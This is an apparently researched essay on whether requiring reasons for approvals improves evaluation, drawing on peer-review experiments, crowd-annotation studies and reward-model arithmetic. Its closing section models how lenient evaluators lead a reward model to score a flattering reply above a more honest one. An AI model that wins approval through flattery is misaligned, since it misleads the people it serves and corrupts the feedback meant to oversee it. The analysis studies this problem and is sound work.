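An organisation that collects justifications may be counting on someone to read them and notice the bad ones. Scientific journals and conferences have long relied on this. When researchers submit a paper, other researchers review it, recommend accepting or rejecting it, and explain their recommendation in a report either way. An editor (or, at a conference, a senior reviewer called a meta-reviewer) weighs up the reports, and the paper's authors read them too.

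Peer reviewers have had to justify approvals as well as rejections for decades. Peer review can therefore show what people write when they have to justify approvals, and how well readers judge those justifications. It can't show what reviewers' verdicts would be like without a written report, because nearly all of them have to write one.

### What reviewers write in a paper's favour

Reviewers support their criticism with evidence far more often than their praise. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews*, examined 550 reviews from four language processing venues. They marked each subjective statement for or against a paper, then looked for any support the reviewer gave, such as an example, an explanation or a suggested remedy.

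| Venue | Praise with evidence | Criticism with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2016 | 28% | 87% |
| ACL 2017 | 27% | 79% |
| COLING 2020 | 35% | 75% |
| ARR 2022 | 30% | 76% |

One reviewer called a paper's approach "interesting and promising" without elaborating. The same reviewer complained that the paper didn't compare its method with enough others, and explained that the baseline had been designed for a different task.

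The average review had two or three favourable statements and about as many critical ones. Reviewers didn't simply dislike the papers, since all 341 ARR reviews, out of 550 reviews in total, were of papers that were later accepted. Guo and colleagues suggest that most reviewers think specific reasons matter more for criticism than for praise. The researchers didn't check whether the evidence was correct, and they used only reviews whose writers had agreed to share them, so ordinary reviews may be worse.

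These figures compare statements within reviews, but whole reports also vary with the verdict. *Large-scale language analysis of peer review reports* found that the reviewer's recommendation had the biggest influence on a report's length and language, while research field and the reviewer's gender had no significant influence. Its explanation is that reviewers who want revisions have to request and justify changes, so they write more than reviewers who recommend accepting or rejecting a paper outright. Reports recommending rejection or major revisions were also less emotional and more analytical.

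*Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals* counted the words in 11,466 reviews of articles that the journals later published. About 17% had fewer than 200 words and 6% had fewer than 100, although a short review may be enough if the reviewer is only checking a revised version.

Longer reports also leave a lot out. *Structured peer review* describes a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals in which reviewers answered nine set questions about each paper. Many also pasted in a conventional report that they had probably written beforehand. The researchers examined 105 of these reports, which typically covered only four of the nine topics. Set questions at least make the reviewer say something about each topic, though the answers may still be careless.

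### Asking reviewers for better criticism

Conference organisers have also set a higher standard for criticism than for praise. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to see how often they would agree. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, reproduce the email that told authors how disagreements would be settled. Under a rule used only for the experiment, the conference would accept a paper that one committee recommended unless the other found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. The committee in favour didn't have to meet a comparable standard.

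In a much larger trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built an AI system to encourage reviewers to improve their reasons. They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of the selected reviews, the system privately pointed out comments that were vague or unprofessional and questions that the paper already answered. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the feedback.

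The system's instructions were to ignore anything a reviewer wrote about a paper's strengths. It would probably ask a reviewer who wrote "not novel" for examples of similar work, but it would not comment if the reviewer wrote "very novel".

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviews that had incorporated most of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't apply to all the reviews that received feedback.

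Scores changed during the review period by amounts that did not differ significantly between the two groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, also not a significant difference. Reviewers received the feedback after submitting their scores, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened if they had expected it while reading the paper.

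Some revisions may have involved little new thought. One reviewer had criticised a paper for considering too few visual tasks. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to detecting objects in images and what challenges would arise. The reviewer copied both questions into the review word for word. This made the review more useful to the authors, but the added text was not evidence of what the reviewer had noticed.

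### Longer reviews look better

The researchers who preferred the revised ICLR reviews may have been influenced partly by their length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, 2023) tested this at NeurIPS 2022 by padding ten reviews without adding any information. For example, they copied the paper's abstract into the summary, repeated the summary under other headings and wrote out the multiple-choice answers as sentences. The padding raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

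The researchers then randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers and meta-reviewers either the original or the padded version of a review, along with the paper. The originals scored an average of 3.73 out of 7 for quality, and the padded versions 4.29. If one person rated the original and another rated the padded version, the padded version had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, counting ties as half.

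Padding also raised the scores on each of the four specific criteria. The score for covering everything a review should cover rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. The score for whether the reviewer had understood the paper rose by 0.25 points. Rating specific criteria therefore didn't stop length from influencing these readers.

Readers can, however, tell good reviews from bad to some extent. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which medical editors rated reviews of an invented paper with known flaws. The editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws. At NeurIPS, when two people rated the same pair of reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring. Reviewers disagree about papers at a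 similar rate, so having someone judge the reasons adds a second judgement about as inconsistent as the first.

The raters in the padding experiment were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, so readers might take more care when a reviewer's pay or reputation depends on the ratings. But reviewers would then have more reason to pad. A contractor that paid annotators according to how good their justifications looked could end up with long justifications that contain very little. NVIDIA's 50-word limit for HelpSteer3-Preference leaves less room for padding than a text box with no limit.

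### Readers who want an approval

Authors rate a review more highly when it recommends accepting their paper. Favourable reviews might really be better, so to test for bias, Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews, each pair rated by the same author for the same paper. One review in each pair recommended acceptance and the other rejection, but they were similar in length and had received similar ratings from people other than the authors. Authors still scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. Ratings from reviewers, meta-reviewers and outside readers showed no strong trend with how favourable a review was.

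*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) had found the same contrast at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Editors and authors rated reviews on a five-point scale before the authors knew whether the journal would accept their paper. Editors gave almost the same average rating to reviews recommending rejection (3.04) and publication (3.14). Authors rated reviews recommending rejection lower, at 2.65 compared with 3.20 for those recommending publication.

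The team that built a chatbot is in a similar position to these authors when it reads reasons for approving the chatbot's replies. It may find weak reasons convincing because it wants the replies to be good. Someone with nothing to gain from either verdict would be a better judge of those reasons.

Authors are useful critics of rejections because they know the paper well and can reply to a reviewer who has misread it. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an analysis by Kargaran and colleagues in which 21.0% of ICLR reviewers raised their scores after the first round and only 1.4% lowered them. Authors' replies can't explain all of this, because reviewers were also moving towards one another. Among the reviews with a reply that the researchers studied closely, scores rose in 62.8% of those that had rated the paper below its average, compared with 20.2% of those that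 had rated it above. Still, authors have an incentive to dispute mistaken criticism but not mistaken praise.

AI outputs usually have no author to appeal a rejection, so an organisation has to arrange for someone to challenge approvals and rejections. If it audits only a few labels, checking approvals is more important when other people already complain about wrong rejections, as programmers do when a reviewer blocks their code.

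### Signing and publishing the reasons

Making reviewers accountable by revealing their names to authors did not noticeably improve their reports in a trial by van Rooyen and colleagues at the BMJ. The researchers sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one of them to be named. Editors, who didn't know which reviewer this was, rated the named reviewers' reports at 3.09 and the anonymous ones at 3.06. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time on their reviews. Reviewers asked to reveal their names were more likely to decline to review (35%, compared with 23% of the others).

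Named reviewers recommended publication in 56% of cases, compared with 47% for anonymous reviewers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if reviewers find it harder to criticise someone who knows their name.

In a later BMJ trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) divided 471 papers between two groups of reviewers. One group's signed reports would go only to the authors, while the other group was told that theirs might also appear online if the journal accepted the paper. The possibility of publication added 25 minutes to the average review, for a total of about three hours, but editors rated the reports about the same (3.40 against 3.36).

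Reviewers in both groups already signed their reports for the authors, so the study tested the effect of wider exposure. Some 55% of the people approached declined to take part. The researchers point out that those who agreed may have been unusually careful to begin with, leaving less room for improvement.

In this trial, reviewers who recommended acceptance spent slightly longer on their reports than those who recommended rejection, and editors rated the two kinds of report about equally. So an approval can come with a careful report, at least when the reviewer is an expert who has several hours.

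Other evidence on signing is mixed. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a research review, includes a trial at a psychiatry journal in which signed reviews were significantly better. It also describes a comparison at the publisher MDPI, where signing was optional and signed reviews were 15% longer. But the reviewers who chose to sign may have been more diligent anyway, and the padding experiment shows why extra length is poor evidence of quality.

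Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that their scale, used for the BMJ's ratings, measures a report's content and tone but can't establish whether the report is accurate. A reviewer could score well for a thorough, constructive report that is wrong about the paper.

### Reviewers who liked the result found fewer errors

Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by planting errors in a paper. *Journal bias*, in Science News, describes an experiment in which the surgeon Seth Leopold and his team wrote two versions of an invented study comparing two ways of giving antibiotics to patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. One treatment worked better in the positive version, and neither did in the other. The versions were otherwise identical, including five subtle errors. The team sent one version or the other to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, who had agreed that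 they might receive a test paper at some point but didn't know this was it.

Of the 210 reviewers who returned reviews, 97% of those with the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those with the other version. Reviewers also scored the positive version's methods higher, although the two methods sections were identical. They reported an average of 0.41 of the five errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. The difference in publication recommendations was clear at one journal (98% against 71%) but not statistically significant at the other (97% against 90%).

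All these reviewers had to write a report whether or not they approved the paper, and most still approved a flawed one. The experiment can't show why they reported more errors when the result was less exciting. They may have read the positive paper less critically, or searched harder for faults in a paper they already wanted to reject. Or they may have noticed the same errors in both but left them out of favourable reports.

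*Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) describes an experiment in which 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal received a paper by two former presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the reviewers who could see the authors' names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who couldn't. Those who saw the names also rated the methods more highly, but both groups found about the same number of planted errors. Seeing the names seems to have lowered the reviewers' threshold for approval without changing what they noticed.

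In both experiments, reviewers rated identical methods higher because of the result or the authors' reputation, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students judged a teacher's accent differently depending on how warm he was. An editor reading praise of the methods in one of these reports could not have known that the result or reputation had influenced it.

Reviewers often miss errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites one experiment in which 68% of reviewers didn't realise that a paper's results failed to support its conclusions, and another in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine major errors. A reader who sees only the reviewer's report can notice vague or contradictory reasons, but finding the errors the reviewer missed requires examining the paper again.

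### Reviews written by AI

AI models can now write a detailed report for any verdict in minutes, so a detailed report is weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, using labels from a detection program that classed 21% of them as AI-generated. The true share is uncertain. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared that program with a new one on reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers. The existing program classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, while the new one classed only 5% that way and put many more in a middle category for reviews written by people and polished by AI.

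Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. The conference's decisions aren't a perfect measure of quality, and they partly reflect the same human scores, which gives human reviewers an advantage in this comparison.

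The researchers also had AI agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 of the papers. The agents' scores averaged 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The words "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. A question that fits any paper is as uninformative as praise like "clear and helpful". When a language model rewrote the papers in response to an AI review, without human supervision, the agents' scores rose by 0.45 points, which Baumann and colleagues attribute to style rather than better science.

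Readers can still like AI reviews. In 2026 AAAI, another AI conference, gave authors an AI review alongside the human ones, using a system that could run code and search the web. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the 5,834 responses to an optional survey favoured the AI reviews on several important criteria, including technical accuracy. Baumann and colleagues count six such criteria out of nine, but add that respondents also thought the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. AAAI's system may have been better than the ones behind the ICLR reviews, but a survey of readers can't show whether it was, given how easily padding impressed the readers at NeurIPS.

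### From reviewing papers to judging outputs

Most differences between peer reviewers and annotators make the reviewers' reasons better. Reviewers are experts who review few papers and can spend an afternoon on each. They are also seldom paid and can refuse, as many did at the BMJ. An annotator may judge dozens of replies a day on unfamiliar subjects, and may lose work by refusing. If experts support only about 30% of their praise with evidence, hurried annotators probably won't do better unless their instructions require evidence.

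The reader's job, however, is often easier with model outputs. An editor can't repeat a clinical trial to check a favourable review, but someone checking the approval of a two-paragraph reply can read the reply and look up its claims. They could do this before seeing the annotator's reasons, so that a long or fluent justification doesn't influence them, and then see whether the annotator missed anything. With a large code change or a report with a hundred citations, though, the reader has the same problem as the editor.

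## What happens to labels when annotators must give reasons

Requiring reasons is easiest to defend if it makes labels more accurate, because an organisation then benefits even if nobody reads the reasons. Kutlu and colleagues tested whether it does in the relevance task described earlier, in which crowd workers decided whether a web page would help with a particular search. They published their first results in 2016 and a fuller analysis in 2020. Their experiment is the closest available test of a two-sided requirement, although the workers judged web pages rather than model outputs.

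### Verdicts with and without an excerpt

The researchers chose 700 web pages covering 43 searches. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. In one version of the task, workers only picked one of four verdicts, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the other, they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their verdict, whatever it was. The researchers collected five verdicts per page for each version and paid five cents per verdict. They let anyone take part and used no test questions to catch careless workers.

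The researchers checked the verdicts against official judgements from 2009, which classed 54% of the pages as relevant. Some pages might have changed since then, so one of the researchers judged the current versions of 200 pages without seeing the official judgements and agreed with 95% of them.

The table shows the results when the researchers ignored the excerpts and counted only the verdicts. They measured agreement between workers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

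| What workers provided | Accuracy of one verdict | Accuracy of the majority of five | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Verdict and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

One verdict from a worker who had to paste an excerpt was almost as accurate as the majority of five from workers who didn't.

This looks like better discrimination, not just a different threshold. Both verdicts needed an excerpt, so the extra effort gave workers little reason to favour either one. Relevant and irrelevant pages were also about equally common, so leaning towards one verdict would have done little to raise accuracy. In the earlier model with two overlapping distributions and a threshold halfway between them, 65% accuracy means the averages for good and bad items are about 0.8 standard deviations apart, while 80% accuracy means they are about 1.7 apart.

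However, the accuracy figures combine both kinds of mistake, so they don't show whether the excerpts mainly kept workers from wrongly calling pages relevant or from wrongly calling them irrelevant. The experiment also can't show the effect of requiring reasons for only one verdict, because every worker in the second group had to justify both.

Finding excerpts took experienced workers little extra time. People who had judged at least 20 pages averaged 29 seconds per page with an excerpt and 27 without. They made up only 8% of the workers but did about half of the judging. Newcomers were much slower at both versions, and they took longer to speed up when they had to find an excerpt. For an organisation whose annotators leave after a few tasks, the requirement would therefore add more time than these averages suggest. Kutlu and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment by Zaidan and others, in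 which people took roughly twice as long to classify film reviews when they had to mark several phrases in each review as reasons.

### A second worker reviews the reason

In another version of the experiment, one worker gave a verdict and an excerpt, and four others then reviewed both alongside the page. Each reviewer could accept or change the verdict, and had to explain their choice in their own words.

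The first worker's verdict was right for 78% of the pages. With four reviewers per page, accuracy rose to 96%. The reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong verdicts and never replaced a correct verdict with an incorrect one.

The benefit depends on how an organisation combines the verdicts. When the researchers gave one worker and one reviewer equal weight and treated every disagreement as "not relevant", accuracy was only 85%.

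Some reviewers refined a verdict instead of reversing it. In an earlier pilot, one worker marked a page about adopting dogs "definitely relevant" and quoted its invitation to view rescue dogs. The reviewer noticed that the organisation was in Australia, guessed that the person searching was American, and changed the verdict to "probably relevant". The instructions hadn't mentioned where the person lived. The researchers learned from the two explanations that their description of the search was incomplete, which they couldn't have learned from the verdicts alone.

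The experiment doesn't show how much the excerpts contributed to the corrections. No group of reviewers saw the verdicts without them, so a second look at the page might have led to the same corrections. Reviewers also agreed with one another more than workers in the other versions did, with a kappa of 0.85, but they had all started from the same verdict and excerpt, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people who judged independently.

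Excerpts may help reviewers less when the task is to judge a chatbot's replies, because a reviewer checking an approval would still have to read the whole reply.

### Who did the work

Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of people. The researchers paid the same for both versions because experienced workers in a pilot took about as long on each. But workers who expected the version with excerpts to take longer might have avoided it, given up on it or rushed through it.

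The pilot paid ten cents for the version with excerpts and five cents for the version without, and the researchers saw essentially the same pattern as under equal pay. Double pay might have attracted better workers, and equal pay might have put some workers off or made them hurry, but accuracy improved under both arrangements, so pay is less likely to be the whole explanation. The pilot covered only 70 pages, though.

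A small number of people also did much of the work. About 415 workers took part in each version, so the experienced 8% were roughly 33 people. A few unusually careful or careless workers among them could have noticeably changed the results.

The researchers checked whether the version with excerpts had attracted more experienced workers. They had lost some of their data by then, so they could use only 43% of the verdicts. Experienced workers did about three quarters of the judging in that portion for both versions. Their accuracy was 63% without excerpts and 78.5% with them, while the accuracy of inexperienced workers was 61.5% and 74.7%. Experience therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although the workers in the two versions could still have differed in other ways.

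A follow-up that Kutlu and others published in 2018 had partly different results. In the original experiment, discarding verdicts whose excerpts overlapped little with those from other workers raised the accuracy of the majority verdict from 92% to as much as 96%. In the follow-up, the same method made the labels less accurate. Kutlu and colleagues haven't established why, and they call for tests on other tasks.

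### Three explanations for the improvement

If the requirement did improve the labels, it may have done so because workers read the pages more closely, because careless workers left, or because workers feared that someone would check their answers.

Closer reading is the most obvious explanation, because a worker has to look at a page to find a passage that supports a verdict. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read while comparing pairs of replies, and it offers some indirect support. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other. But annotators who went back and forth between the two replies at least twice disagreed more often, so extra looking isn't always a sign of better judgement. These are only correlations. Annotators may have gone back and forth because the replies were hard to tell apart, in which case they would have disagreed anyway.

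The timings in Kutlu and colleagues' experiment are a problem for this explanation. Experienced workers were about 15 percentage points more accurate when they had to supply excerpts, but they took only two seconds longer, even though they also had to copy and paste text. The researchers suggest that people already look for a supporting passage when they judge a page, and that the requirement only makes this explicit. But if workers had already been doing this, their accuracy shouldn't have risen so much. Perhaps they read for about as long but with a clearer idea of what to look for, or perhaps different people did the two tasks.

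Requiring annotators to support their verdicts with excerpts could raise accuracy even if no one reads more closely, because careless workers might leave. Someone who wants to click through as many pages as possible can give a random verdict in a second, but finding a plausible excerpt for it takes some work, so that person might prefer a different task.

A rough calculation shows how many careless workers this explanation would need. Suppose that careful workers are right 80% of the time in either version and careless ones click at random, so they are right 50% of the time. If c is the share of verdicts that come from careless workers, accuracy without excerpts would be

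0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.5 × c = 0.65

This gives c = 0.5, so half of all verdicts in the version without excerpts would have to be random, and none in the version with excerpts. That is a high share, even for a site where the researchers had not screened anyone.

There is better evidence that the requirement removed a smaller number of bad verdicts. The researchers also combined the five verdicts using a method that gives less weight to workers who seem unreliable. This raised accuracy from 84% to 86% when workers did not have to provide excerpts, but made no difference when they did. The researchers take this as a sign that the excerpts had already filtered out some poor work. But the method doesn't measure a worker's reliability well from a handful of pages, so it may have missed many careless workers.

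Fear of being checked could have made the same workers more careful. An employer can check little from a verdict alone, but software can immediately check whether a pasted excerpt appears on the page. The researchers ignored the excerpts in their main analysis, but workers didn't know that. Expecting to be checked would be a form of accountability, and it might have made workers more careful even though nobody questioned them about their answers. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see what workers were thinking, and suggest that future researchers interview or observe workers.

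The best policy depends on why the labels improve. If the improvement comes from closer reading, annotators need to give a reason for every label. If it comes from careless annotators leaving, a short test at the start might achieve the same result more cheaply. If it comes from fear of being checked, asking for reasons occasionally could be enough, as long as annotators can't predict when.

An experiment could test whether writing reasons itself improves annotators' judgements, or whether the improvement comes from fear of being checked or from some annotators quitting. Researchers could hire annotators at an hourly rate, decide only after they had started which ones must give reasons, and count how many quit in each group. They could also tell half of those writing reasons that a reviewer would check the reasons, and the other half that the text would be deleted unread. If annotators who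 expected nobody to read their reasons still made better judgements than those who gave none, and no more of them had quit, fear and departures couldn't explain the improvement.

### Required reasons that didn't help

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), crowd workers labeled images, explained their answers when they disagreed with others, and then reviewed one another's explanations. According to Kutlu and colleagues, the justifications didn't make the labels more accurate unless the researchers did something further with them. When crowd workers wrote test questions for language models, asking for explanations alone didn't improve the data either. Many of those explanations were trivial or reused by the same worker across questions.

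Workers in these experiments explained themselves in their own words, whereas those judging web pages had to copy text from the page, which may partly account for the different results. Someone can write "it seems relevant" without opening the page, but has to open it to copy a passage. Kutlu and colleagues chose excerpts partly because other researchers had found free text hard to check. They concede that excerpts limit what workers can say, and some of their own workers asked for a comment box.

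Even requiring excerpts might improve approvals of model outputs less than it improved relevance judgments of web pages. One passage near the top can be enough to judge a page relevant, but an annotator who stops at the first good sentence of a reply could miss a false claim further down.

Showing workers a reason against their answer has had better results. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Drapeau and others, in which workers gave a reason for their label, then read an argument for the opposite label and could change their minds. Accuracy generally improved, but the procedure cost more, and the researchers found that spending the same money on additional ordinary labels improved accuracy further. An organisation thinking of requiring reasons should make the same comparison. If writing a reason doubles the time per label, the organisation could instead have two people judge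 each output.

### Studies of model outputs

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators to choose between model outputs with or without giving reasons, or to have compared reasons for approvals with reasons for rejections. Several recent projects have tested related changes or required reasons without testing their effect.

Sun and colleagues had six computer science graduate students go through recordings of AI agents step by step and give written reasons for judging each one a success or a failure. The students also had to identify the type of error that caused each failure, and rate each successful agent on its efficiency and how well it followed what the user wanted. The researchers wanted to discourage snap judgements and give senior reviewers something specific to discuss when annotators disagreed.

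Three annotators judged each of 1,128 runs, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Pairs of senior reviewers settled the rest or discarded runs with other problems. When reviewers later re-examined 373 difficult runs, they found 18 labels that were simply wrong. The whole process took about 800 hours and produced careful labels, but there was no comparison group that gave only verdicts, so we can't tell how much the written reasons contributed.

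Other researchers reached the same rate of unanimity by giving annotators clearer instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to judge replies to questions about images. During pilot rounds, some annotators objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Others had no clear rule for replies that were true but useless, such as describing a detailed picture as "a photo of a person". The researchers then told annotators to look for major errors and major omissions, and explained what counted as each. The share of replies on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons between two replies without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

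Yasunaga and colleagues revised the instructions between rounds and didn't randomly assign annotators to the old or new version, so practice or easier examples may have contributed. Annotators can also agree more often because they all ignore the same small faults. Still, the revised instructions made it clearer that approval meant the annotator had found no major error or omission. Clarifying what approval means may improve labels with less effort than asking annotators to write more.

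The number of outputs annotators approve also depends on what they have to check. Yasunaga and colleagues gave experts answers to questions in mathematics and other academic subjects. All the answers had reached the correct result, but the experts had to check the reasoning as well. The team discarded about 40% of the answers because the experts found flaws in the reasoning. Annotators who looked only at the final result would have approved all of them.

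### Lawyers who judged better with less work

Making annotators examine more criteria doesn't necessarily improve their judgements. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge documents that an AI model had written for 30 legal tasks. For each task, the researchers had told the model to write excellent, good and intermediate documents. Each lawyer alternated between two methods from one task to the next, either scoring documents against a detailed list of criteria, called a rubric, or comparing them in pairs.

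| | Detailed rubric | Comparison of two documents |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Higher-quality document scored higher or chosen | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking | 0.150 | 0.908 |

The correlation is much higher than you might expect from the individual results because the researchers first combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task, and many slightly accurate comparisons can produce a very accurate ranking.

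When the researchers compared rubric scores on single criteria, documents of different quality tied about three quarters of the time, so lawyers were spending time on points that didn't distinguish the documents. A requirement to justify approvals could cause the same problem if annotators had to fill in a standard list regardless of what mattered in the output.

The comparisons may have done well partly because lawyers chose longer documents. Higher-quality documents tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 further pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, lawyers would have picked the better document about 56% of the time, close to the 54% for rubrics. The comparison with rubrics is inexact because length may have helped the rubric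 scores too. A longer legal document may also be better if it covers more exceptions. It is therefore unclear whether the lawyers were judging quality or using length as a shortcut, and written reasons might have helped to show which.

The experiment also didn't test written justifications. A rubric makes people look at particular features, whereas a justification lets them choose which features to mention. Even if a rubric produces less accurate scores, it records where a document gained or lost points, unlike a bare comparison.

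Comparisons aren't always better than judging outputs one at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies in both ways. Agreement between students was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the preference implied by a student's separate ratings matched the same student's choice in the direct comparison only 60% of the time, including cases in which the student had no preference. If the format alone changes people's choices this much, a test of required reasons should use the same format for everyone. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the reasons.

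### Reasons copied from a chatbot

Most of the evidence from crowd workers was collected when inventing a plausible reason took some effort. An annotator can now give a chatbot the two replies and a verdict, then paste in the justification it writes.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected people's preferences between chatbot replies, along with written explanations for 28% of the choices. After auditing the explanations, the researchers removed annotators who had copied and pasted reasons or seemed to have used AI to write them. This may have improved the data, but it wasn't an experiment, and there appears to be no controlled test of AI-written justifications in preference collection.

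If annotators pasted in reasons written by a chatbot, each of the three explanations for the improvement in Kutlu and colleagues' experiment would apply less. An annotator could supply a reason without reading the output. Careless workers could stay, because a fluent justification would take them almost no effort. Fear of being checked could still make people more careful, but only if they believed that a reviewer could recognise AI-written text or would ask them about it. Requiring an excerpt wouldn't prevent this, because a chatbot can find a suitable sentence as easily as it can write one.

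*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading GPT-4o's arguments for and against possible answers to questions changed how plausible people thought the answers were. Even a conscientious annotator who uses a chatbot only to help word a reason might therefore end up changing the verdict as well. If the chatbot is related to the one that wrote the reply, the label could partly reflect the model's assessment of its own output.

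## What reward models learn from justified labels

Requiring evaluators to give reasons can change a reward model even if it isn't trained on them, because any shift in evaluators' approval thresholds changes the labels and, through them, the rewards. Developers can also use the reasons to train generative reward models.

### When the threshold moves for every output

Suppose evaluators judge one output at a time. Let r be the output's quality, measured as the log-odds that it is good, so 0 means a 50% chance and 1 means about 73%. Let b be the approval threshold on the same scale. An evaluator's impression of an output varies a little from one reading to the next, so they will sometimes approve an output that falls just short of the threshold. If this variation follows a logistic distribution, then

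P(approval) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − b))

A reward model trained on single verdicts fits this formula with one number, the reward, in place of r − b. With enough labels, the fitted reward will equal quality minus threshold, because the verdicts alone can't separate the two.

In the earlier example about effort, the threshold was 0.4 (−0.41 in log-odds) when only rejections needed reasons and 0.5 (0 in log-odds) when both verdicts did. An organisation that starts requiring reasons for approvals too would therefore lower every fitted reward by 0.41.

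| Quality of the output | Approval rate, reasons for rejections only | Fitted reward | Approval rate, reasons for both | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 1.41 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 0.61 | 55% | 0.20 |
| −0.2 | 55% | 0.21 | 45% | −0.20 |

The outputs keep the same order and the same gaps between their rewards, and reinforcement learning usually depends only on the gaps. For example, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained its best chatbot by having it write four replies to each prompt and comparing each reply's reward with the average of the other three, so subtracting 0.41 from all four rewards would have made no difference.

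The shift does matter to a developer who uses absolute scores. If the developer trains on every output with a reward above zero, the last output in the table would be kept under the old rule and dropped under the new one, although its quality is the same.

Bradley-Terry rewards are unsuitable for this kind of filtering. The NVIDIA researchers found that their best model's rewards ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and that a reply with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues for rewards that developers can compare across prompts, with about 80% of responses that score 0.8 being correct. A developer who fitted such scores to approvals would have to keep the approval threshold stable, or the same score would mean something different after each change to the feedback form.

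An extreme threshold also makes each label less informative. The information a yes-or-no label gives about quality is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of approval. This is 0.25 when evaluators approve half the outputs and 0.0475 when they approve 95%. If evaluators approve 95% of outputs to avoid writing reasons for rejections, the developer needs about five times as many labels to measure the same difference in quality with the same precision as if they approved half.

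### When flattering outputs face a lower threshold

The threshold may also depend on the output. For example, evaluators may enjoy approving a reply that flatters them, or struggle to say what is wrong with it. If this lowers the threshold for flattering outputs by g, their fitted reward is r − b + g, so the reward model scores them g higher than it otherwise would.

Let b be 0 and g be 0.5. An honest reply with a quality of 1.0 gets a reward of 1.0, while a flattering reply with a quality of 0.7 gets 1.2. Evaluators approve the honest reply 73% of the time and the flattering one 77% of the time, so the reward model ranks the worse reply higher. If evaluators used the same threshold for both, they would approve the flattering reply only 67% of the time.

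Collecting more labels doesn't fix this, because it only makes the model's estimate of 1.2 for the flattering reply more precise. Discarding the scores furthest from the rest doesn't help either if most evaluators are lenient towards flattery.

Requiring reasons for approvals may not help. If the requirement raises the threshold by 0.41 for both replies, the honest reply's reward falls to 0.59 and the flattering reply's to 0.79, so the flattering reply still ranks first. The ranking improves only if approving a flattering reply becomes harder than approving an honest one, which reduces g. A lower overall approval rate therefore doesn't show that the requirement has made the reward model favour flattery less.

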